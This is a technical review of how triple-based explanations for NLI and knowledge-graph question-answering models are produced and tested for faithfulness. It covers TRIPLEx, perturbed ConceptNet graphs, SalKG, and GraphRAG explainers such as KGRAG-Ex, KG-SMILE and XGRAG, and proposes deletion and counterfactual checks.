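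A figure as high as 60% for the wrong triples is quite possible, because a model can often predict an NLI label from the hypothesis alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier without the premise, and it did far better than always choosing the most common label. The paper attributes this to crowd workers writing hypotheses differently depending on the label they have to produce. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tried the same approach on ten datasets and recommends that every new NLI dataset report a hypothesis-only baseline.

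These results show that a model could ignore the premise, but they don't show that DeBERTa does. If a classifier did ignore it, TRIPLEx would give a misleading explanation. The algorithm never changes the hypothesis, so every candidate would keep the original label. TRIPLEx would then choose the most general candidate and present facts from the premise as the explanation, though none of them affected the prediction.

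A model can also use both texts without understanding either. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of program-generated logic problems, tested a crude rule that outputs "uncertain" if the statement in question doesn't occur in the paragraph. Otherwise, the rule checks for fixed negation phrases to decide between "true" and "false". It got 71.8% of the problems right. A model that works like this may well give the same label when triples replace the paragraph, as long as the triples preserve the words it looks for.

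How much a retained label proves also depends on which label it is. Keeping "neutral" proves very little, because it is the correct label for almost any irrelevant premise. Keeping "entailment" is better evidence, because an irrelevant premise should rarely entail the hypothesis. The leaderboard that provided the scores for RTE, AXb and AXg counts "neutral" and "contradiction" as a single label, "not entailment", so triples that have nothing to do with the hypothesis could be accepted there as an explanation of a contradiction.

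Even a good match doesn't show that the model reached the label in the same way both times. In the Cairo example, DeBERTa may have compared 15 million tonnes with 10,000 when given the premise, and with 4,000 when given the triples. It may also have reacted to the odd grammar of an off-distribution input like "Government encourage finance in waste sector".

Running the model again with "15 million tonnes" instead of "10,000 tonnes" in the premise would help to tell these possibilities apart, because the hypothesis would then follow from the premise. If the label changes to "entailment", the model does use the figure, and the explanation left out an important reason. If the label stays the same, the model doesn't use the figure that should have decided the question, and its correct prediction was partly luck.

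### When keeping the label is suspicious

A retained label can be more useful as a warning about the model. Suppose that TRIPLEx explains the entailment prediction about the mice and red wine with these triples:

- (organisms, given, matter)
- (matter, found in, liquid)
- (organisms, lived longer despite, fatty food)

Nothing here supports a claim about mice or wine, so a classifier that still outputs "entailment" is probably using a shortcut, perhaps relying on the hypothesis alone or on shared words such as "lived longer despite". TRIPLEx tends to find such cases because it chooses the most general candidate, although Setzu and colleagues don't describe this as a purpose of the algorithm.

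Before concluding that the model uses a shortcut, a user should rule out the strange grammar of the triples as the cause of the label. An easy test is to rewrite the triples as a normal sentence: "Organisms given matter found in a liquid lived longer despite fatty food." If the label is still "entailment", the grammar isn't the cause. Running the model with an unrelated premise would then show whether the label depends on the premise at all.

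To find out how often TRIPLEx reveals shortcuts, researchers could plant some. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) does this by adding a statement s that is always true to a premise q. Since

$$q\land s\equiv q$$

the correct label can't change. For example, we could add "and wine is wine" to a premise. If this changes the model's label from "neutral" to "entailment", the added words must be responsible, and a faithful explanation has to include them. TRIPLEx could fail in two ways. The extractor might drop the statement because it isn't much of a fact, or the alignment score might rank it below the ordinary triples. A researcher could count both failures over a few hundred examples.

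### Why more general words fail under negation

Replacing a word with a more general one usually makes a statement weaker. If the mice drank red wine, they drank wine. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (2019) calls a context that allows this inference *upward entailing*. In a *downward entailing* context, the inference goes from the general word to the specific one. *HELP* (2019) explains that negation reverses the direction. If the mice did not drink wine, they did not drink red wine, but mice that did not drink red wine may have drunk white.

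TRIPLEx's triples remain true in upward contexts, though they may be too vague to support the label. They can be false under negation.

If a premise says that the mice did not drink red wine and the hypothesis says that they did, the label is "contradiction". The triple (mice, did not drink, alcohol) also contradicts the hypothesis, so even a perfect classifier would keep the label. TRIPLEx would prefer this triple to (mice, did not drink, red wine) because "alcohol" is two levels higher than "red wine". Someone who reads the preferred triple without the premise would believe that the mice drank no alcohol, when they may have drunk beer.

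The label check can't prevent this error, because the false triple still supports the label. A better algorithm would first work out whether each word can be replaced with a more general or a more specific one while keeping the statement true. It would then leave words under negation unchanged or replace them with more specific ones. This requires the full sentence, because words like "no" and "every" also affect which replacements are valid, and an extractor may drop them.

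The classifier may handle negation badly too. *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) describes the transformer models of its time as routinely failing in downward contexts, though it reports that extra training on recognising the direction helped a lot. A classifier with this weakness could reject "alcohol" in the example for no good reason, and the user would then get a true explanation only because of that mistake.

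Researchers could use existing data to check how common these problems are. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) includes negated examples with substituted words, and the words in its test examples, such as "dog" and "building", never appear as substitutes in its training examples. AXb, one of the datasets in the TRIPLEx evaluation, labels its sentence pairs by the feature they test, including negation and downward contexts, but Setzu and colleagues don't report results for these groups separately.

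### Tests that would settle the rest

Some of the advantages that Setzu and colleagues claim for TRIPLEx need no further experiment. It doesn't use a text generator, so it can't invent a fluent story. A reader who has the premise can also see that "finance in waste sector" comes from "private investment in the refuse sector", and can judge whether the replacement is fair. But tracing a triple to the premise doesn't show whether the model used it.

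The simplest way to test whether the model uses the triples is leave-one-out deletion, applied to triples instead of words. For the Cairo example, this takes five more runs of the model. If deleting the triple about the 4,000 tonnes lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.9 to 0.3, and deleting any other triple hardly changes it, the top rank is justified. The two triples about finance also need to be deleted together, because the model could use either one when the other is missing. Setzu and colleagues plan to mask triples that don't contribute to the prediction, mainly to make the explanations shorter.

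However, these deletions measure how the model uses the triples, and the user wants to know how it used the premise. A researcher should therefore also delete the matching words from the premise. If removing "4,000 tonnes of waste is left behind" from the premise doesn't affect the model's output, but removing the 10,000 tonnes does, then the explanation can replace the premise only in the sense that the model gives both the same label.

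A comparison with random triples would show how strong a test the label check is. *JustLogic* uses a similar control, swapping paragraphs between problems so that a model that reasons correctly should always answer "uncertain". For TRIPLEx, a researcher could combine triples from another premise with the original hypothesis. These random triples need the same search through more general words, because that search gives the real triples many chances to pass. The label check tests almost nothing if the search finds a candidate with the right label for 80% of the random sets, but it is a fairly strong test if the figure is 10%.

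A researcher could also ask an observer to predict how the model will label related inputs, with and without the triples, as in the simulatability tests of free-text rationales. For instance, the observer could predict whether the label would change if Cairo produced 15 million tonnes a day. A reader who had only the five triples might not know that the premise contains a figure for daily production. With human observers, this experiment would also show whether people can understand triples without the text.

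A research catalogue has listed the TRIPLEx software since 2023, but no other group appears to have published an evaluation of it. The missing tests would need little computing power. If each explanation had five triples, deleting them one at a time for all 276 RTE examples would take 1,380 runs of the classifier.

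## Triple explanations in question answering over knowledge graphs

TRIPLEx extracts its triples after the model has made its prediction, so a user can't tell whether the model relied on them. Some question-answering systems instead give the model triples as part of its input, so a researcher can remove one, run the model again and see whether the answer changes.

Removing a triple tests its effect directly, and is less artificial than deleting words from a sentence, because a list of nine triples is about as normal an input as a list of ten. The test can still miss a triple's effect, because the model may know the fact from its training and give the same answer without the triple. If two triples contain the same fact, removing either one alone may also change nothing, as with "superb" and "loved" in a film review.

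The triples come from a knowledge graph, a network of entities connected by labelled relations. ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts, contains triples such as (child, at location, classroom).

### Attention over paths in a graph

Around 2020, systems for question answering over knowledge graphs combined a text model such as BERT with a second network for the graph. For each possible answer to a question, the text model produced one vector from the words, the second network produced another from the related part of ConceptNet, and a classifier scored the answer from both. Many graph networks used attention to average over *paths*, which are chains of connected triples. Developers offered the paths with the most attention as an explanation of the answer.

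Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, doubted that the models used these paths the way a human reader would. They trained two models, RN and MHGRN, with the original graph. Then they kept the models fixed and altered the whole graph in one of five ways:

- They swapped the relations of randomly chosen pairs of triples.
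- They replaced each relation with the least plausible one.
- They rewired each triple to an entity that had no link to its first entity.
- They deleted all but ten triples.
- They trained a policy to choose new relations that made the triples implausible but kept the model's answers correct.

The table shows accuracy in percent on two sets of multiple-choice questions, for RN and then MHGRN.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
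|---|---|---|
| None (text model only) | 53.4 / 53.4 | 62.0 / 62.0 |
| Original | 56.9 / 57.2 | 66.8 / 68.0 |
| Swapped relations | 53.4 / 53.4 | 67.0 / 67.3 |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4 / 52.2 | 66.8 / 67.6 |
| Rewired | 53.4 / 52.2 | 66.6 / 67.0 |
| Ten triples left | 52.2 / 51.0 | 66.8 / 67.6 |
| Relations chosen by the policy | 55.2 / 55.5 | 67.3 / 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, no change to the graph lowered accuracy by more than one point, even when only ten triples were left. Another experiment by Raman and colleagues suggests a reason. When they replaced the graph's vector with zeros, RN still answered 64.8% of questions correctly, 2.8 points more than the text model alone. The original graph had added 4.8 points, so more than half of that gain didn't require information from the graph when answering and may have come from training instead.

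On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, each of the four simpler changes eliminated the graph's whole benefit, so the models did depend on the graph's content. Only the trained policy preserved any of the benefit, about half. It was rewarded for correct answers, so it may have found relations that happen to push these particular models towards the right answer. The policy's result shows that the models don't interpret relations as people do, but not that they ignore relations.

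One question was about James, who didn't print his cards because he wanted to be more personal. In the original graph, the path with the most attention was (print, antonym, handwritten), which looks like a sensible reason for the answer "handwritten". After the policy altered the graph, the top path was (print, not desires, handwritten), which makes no sense. If a model does nearly as well with triples like this, it probably didn't rely on the meaning of "antonym" to reach its answers. Accuracy is an average, so it can't show which individual explanations were wrong. To find out, Raman and colleagues would have had to remove the top path for each question and check whether the answer changed.

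The explanations weren't very plausible either. Three people rated the top paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, the paths from the original graph averaged about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for relevance to the question. The raters agreed only slightly, so these averages are rough.

### Training a model to attend to useful triples

Attention in these models learns only from whether the final answer is right. In *SALKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) wanted to teach it directly which parts of the graph to use. They scored each node or path by leave-one-out deletion, measuring how much the model's probability for an answer fell when that node or path was removed. They reversed the sign for wrong answers, so a high score always means that the node or path helps the model answer correctly. They then marked the top 10% of nodes or paths as useful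 and trained a new model to attend to them. A separate label recorded whether the graph as a whole helped with the question.

Using both kinds of label improved one model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.4% to 74.1%. The labels for nodes and paths did badly on their own, and in one case accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 68.4% to 51.5%. Chan and colleagues think this is because the graph doesn't help with every question, but training on these labels alone makes the model attend to part of it anyway.

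They also write that their method beat randomly chosen labels in every setting, but in their tables, random labels gave higher accuracy than the node and path labels alone in 4 of 11 settings. The deletion scores were therefore not a reliable guide to which triples the model should attend to.

When the researchers supplied the labels at test time, accuracy rose as high as 98.6%. But they had created those labels from the correct answer, so the labels could reveal the answer, much as a selector network can pass on a code for the label.

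SalKG's labels also have a different purpose from an explanation. They mark what helps the model answer correctly, whereas someone investigating a wrong answer wants to find the triple that caused it.

### Removing parts of a retrieved graph

Newer systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which puts the retrieved information into the prompt of a large language model. In GraphRAG, this information comes from a knowledge graph, which developers often build by having a language model extract triples from documents. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) compared the two approaches on question answering and summarisation and found that each has its own strengths.

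Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025), in *KGRAG-Ex*, built such a system for medical questions. It answers and explains a question as follows:

1. Find the entities in the question and locate them in the graph.
2. Find the shortest path between them.
3. Turn the path into text, and have the language model answer with this text as context.
4. Remove one node, relation or triple from the path at a time, and ask again.
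5. Report the element whose removal changed the answer most often.

Each triple is linked to the document it was extracted from, so a user can check an influential fact at its source. If the graph contains no path between the entities, the system uses ordinary retrieval instead, and there are no triples to remove.

Their example is a question about a baby whose missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid (oligohydramnios), which caused underdeveloped lungs (pulmonary hypoplasia). The model has to say whether this is an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The retrieved path links the lung condition to the lack of fluid through a third condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension of the newborn. With this path, the model answered "an association". When the researchers removed the third condition, it answered "a sequence".

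The system therefore reports persistent pulmonary hypertension to the user as the most important condition for answering the question. This is misleading, because the correct answer is "a sequence" (the Potter sequence). The third condition did affect the answer, but it seems to have led the model away from the correct one. This would be very useful to a developer, but a user would probably take the message as support for the model's answer.

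The example also shows that removing more of the path can affect the answer less. Removing only the relation "has risk factor" from the second triple changed the answer to "a sequence", but removing that whole triple did not. One possible reason is that deleting a node or relation leaves an incomplete triple, and the odd text may itself affect the answer. The answer may also vary from run to run, which Balanos and colleagues could have checked by asking the same question several times with the full path.

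For 57 of 128 questions from one medical dataset, removing triples had more effect than removing single nodes or relations, as expected, since a triple contains more information. The method needed about 20 calls to the language model per question, compared with more than 60 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes five tokens at a time from retrieved text. Balanos and colleagues describe the explanations as faithful, but they did not compare them with any independent evidence of what the model used.

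### Fitting a linear model to the graph

Removing one element at a time misses facts that can stand in for each other. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, instead remove random groups of triples, as LIME does with words. For each of 20 altered graphs, they measure how similar the new answer is to the original one, and fit

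$$S_i=\beta_0+\sum_{k}\beta_k W_{ik}P_{ik}+\epsilon_i$$

where $S_i$ is the similarity for graph i, $P_{ik}$ is the change to part k of the graph, $W_{ik}$ is a weight and $\epsilon_i$ is the error. The coefficients $\beta_k$ are the importance scores.

The weights should make altered graphs count more when they are close to the original. The paper gives them as

$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{C_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

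with $C_i$ the cosine *similarity* between the two graphs. LIME has a distance in this place. With σ = 1, an unchanged graph would get a weight of 0.37 and a graph with a similarity of 0.5 would get 0.78, which is the wrong way round. This may only be a slip in the paper.

The linear model fit perfectly, with average errors below 10⁻¹⁵. This is suspicious, because a language model's answers are unlikely to lie exactly on a straight line or plane. A regression always fits perfectly when it has as many coefficients as observations, just as a straight line can always pass through two points. With only 20 altered graphs, this is a likely explanation, and the perfect fit would then not show how well the scores predict the effect of another change.

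For ten questions about diabetes, the researchers compared the scores with the nodes that ought to matter. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.878 when the language model always chose the most probable next token and 0.744 when it chose more randomly. These figures measure agreement with the expected evidence, which the model may not have used.

Their test of "faithfulness" correlates the agreement scores with the published accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo, so it doesn't examine the model's reliance on the graph either. A high correlation would mean that the explanations look more correct where the model is more accurate, which could be true even if they don't reflect how it reached its answers. The reported correlations are also inconsistent. For the two settings, the text gives 0.933 and 0.070, but the table gives 0.976 and 0.846.

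### What XGRAG's scores measure

Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, criticise KGRAG-Ex for having no proper evaluation of its explanations. Their method also removes nodes or edges (an edge is a single triple), but it can explain answers in free text as well as multiple-choice answers. If $a_0$ is the original answer and $a_p$ the answer without component p, then the importance of p is

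$$\mathrm{Imp}(p)=1-\mathrm{sim}(a_0,a_p)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two answers' vectors. Dividing by the largest importance for the question gives the final score:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_{\mathrm{norm}}(p)=\frac{\mathrm{Imp}(p)}{\max_{p'}\mathrm{Imp}(p')}$$

Suppose that removing one triple gives an answer with a similarity of 0.60 to the original, and removing another gives 0.95. The importances are 0.40 and 0.05, and dividing both by the larger one gives final scores of 1 and 0.125. Similarities of 0.98 and 0.9975 would give the same final scores, even though neither removal meaningfully changed the answer. A model that answers from memory and only varies its wording would therefore appear to rely heavily on some part of the graph. Showing the importances before the division would avoid this.

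Because cosine similarity is poor at detecting changed numbers, a triple could also get a low score even if removing it changed the answer from "10,000 tonnes" to "4,000 tonnes".

The system first merges different names for the same entity, such as "Watch", "The Watch" and "Gold Watch". Without this step, a watch removed under one name would still be in the graph under another. In a test on the story of Goldilocks, merging raised the F1 score of the explanations from 0.41 to 0.71.

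Li and colleagues compared XGRAG with RAG-Ex on questions about stories and trivia. In the table, F1 measures how closely the components a method marks match the reference labels. The other columns give the overlap between the top 10%, 30% or 50% of components in the method's ranking and in the reference ranking.

| What the method removes | F1 | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
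| Words (RAG-Ex) | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Sentences (RAG-Ex) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Nodes (XGRAG) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Edges (XGRAG) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

XGRAG beats the text-based method on all measures when nodes are compared with words, but the results are mixed when edges are compared with sentences. Removing edges does better than removing sentences on F1, ties in the top 30%, and does worse in the top 10% and the top 50%. The edge results are the relevant ones for someone who wants triples as explanations, and they contradict the paper's claim that XGRAG is better on all measures at both levels.

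A random ranking would overlap with the reference by about 10%, 30% and 50% in the last three columns. Removing edges is therefore slightly worse than chance in the top half, and removing nodes is only slightly better. Removing words gives an overlap of 0.19, where chance would give 0.50. A method that picks up anything about the model should not do so much worse than chance, so the word-level comparison may have a technical problem.

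The more serious issue is that Li and colleagues' reference labels count a component as relevant if its text is similar to the model's answer. In one story, the question is what Lucie and Mrs. Tiggy-Winkle set off to do, and the answer is to wash clothes, so the node "Clothes" counts as relevant. But this is a well-known children's story by Beatrix Potter, and a model might answer from memory. Removing "Clothes" would then have no effect, and a faithful explanation would give it a score of zero, but the evaluation would count that as a mistake.

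A method that ranked components only by their similarity to the answer, without rerunning the model, would get a perfect score on this evaluation. The scores therefore don't measure how well XGRAG detects what the model relied on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that similarity may bias the results, and suggest having people or stronger language models rate relevance. Those ratings would also describe what ought to matter for the answer rather than what the model relied on.

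A more informative test would be to change the graph and check whether the answer changes to match. If a researcher changes the graph so that the two characters set off to *sell* clothes, and the model answers "to sell clothes", the model must have used that triple. If it still answers "to wash clothes", it probably relied on its memory or on another part of the graph. A few hundred such changes would provide reference labels based on the model's behaviour.

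### When the extractor misses a fact

Removing triples can test only those in the graph. In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) studied how much the quality of triple extraction matters. They built two sets of questions, one from medical abstracts and one from encyclopedia articles, using documents in which people had already marked the correct triples. This let them compare automatically extracted graphs with an ideal one.

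Research has found that inaccurate or missing triples can limit how well the whole system works. Small models trained for extraction produced cleaner triples than a large language model given only a few examples in its prompt, which made the answers more reliable. KGRAG-Ex and XGRAG both use a language model to extract their triples.

In TRIPLEx, the model receives the full text even if a triple is missing, so the explanation can leave out a fact that the model used, as it may have done with the 10,000 tonnes of rubbish in Cairo. In GraphRAG, if the extractor misses the fact that aspirin can cause a certain heart defect, the model doesn't receive it. The answer may then be wrong, but the list of triples still accurately records what the model got from the graph. This advantage disappears if the system also gives the model passages from the original documents, because the model can then get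 the missing fact from them.

Nishida and colleagues also compared two ways of turning triples into text. A fixed template that lists each triple led to more accurate answers than summaries by a language model, which sometimes left facts out or invented them. A template should also make explanations more reliable, because removing a triple deletes only one line. A language model might rewrite the whole summary, making it unclear which change affected the answer.

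### Triples that the model writes itself

A language model can also write triples as part of its reasoning. In *Boosting Language Models Reasoning with Chain-of-Knowledge Prompting*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) prompt a model with worked examples, each containing a list of evidence triples, a short explanation and an answer. The model then produces all three for a new question.

One of their questions is whether the sentence "Derrick White backhanded a shot" is plausible. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrote that White is most likely a hockey player, but he plays basketball, so it got the answer wrong. If the model has to write this claim as a triple, a program can look it up in a knowledge base, which is much harder with a claim inside a paragraph.

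Wang and colleagues combine this check with a second one in a single reliability score:

$$C=\gamma\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}f_v(t_j)+(1-\gamma)\,f_u$$

$f_v$ rates how well triple $t_j$ matches the knowledge base, and γ is normally 0.5. If a triple isn't in the knowledge base, a model trained on the knowledge base estimates whether it is true. $f_u$ is the similarity between the written explanation and a text containing the question, the triples and the answer. If the score is too low, the system adds correct triples from the knowledge base to the prompt and the model tries again.

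Wang and colleagues call $f_u$ a measure of faithfulness and cite Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. But it only compares the model's outputs with each other and with the question. A model that first chose its answer and then wrote triples and an explanation to match would get a high score. The score can also hide a factual error. If three triples get 1, 1 and 0.1 and the similarity is 0.9, the score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.8, even though one of the triples is probably false.

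As with any chain of thought, the triples a model writes may not be what led to its answer. The knowledge base can show that White plays basketball, but not that the model used this fact. A researcher can test this by changing "basketball player" to "hockey player" in the model's triple, for example, and seeing whether the answer changes.

The content of the triples may matter less than one might expect, though the evidence for this is indirect. Wang and colleagues report that the model's performance was not strongly connected to whether the triples and explanations in their worked examples were valid. The examples may mainly teach the model a format. However, this finding only concerns the examples, so the model could still depend on the triples it writes for a new question.

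Other systems have the model choose triples from a graph instead of writing them. Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues describe one, Think-on-Graph, in which a language model moves through the graph step by step and keeps the most promising paths. Their own system can put a chain of triples from the graph into the prompt. They give the example of a question that links glucose binding to a disease and then to another condition, and say that a model asked this without the chain may reply that it doesn't have enough information. If the model can answer only with the triples, that is good evidence that it needs them, much better than a match between the triples and the answer. A researcher would still have to remove the triples one at a time to find out which were necessary.
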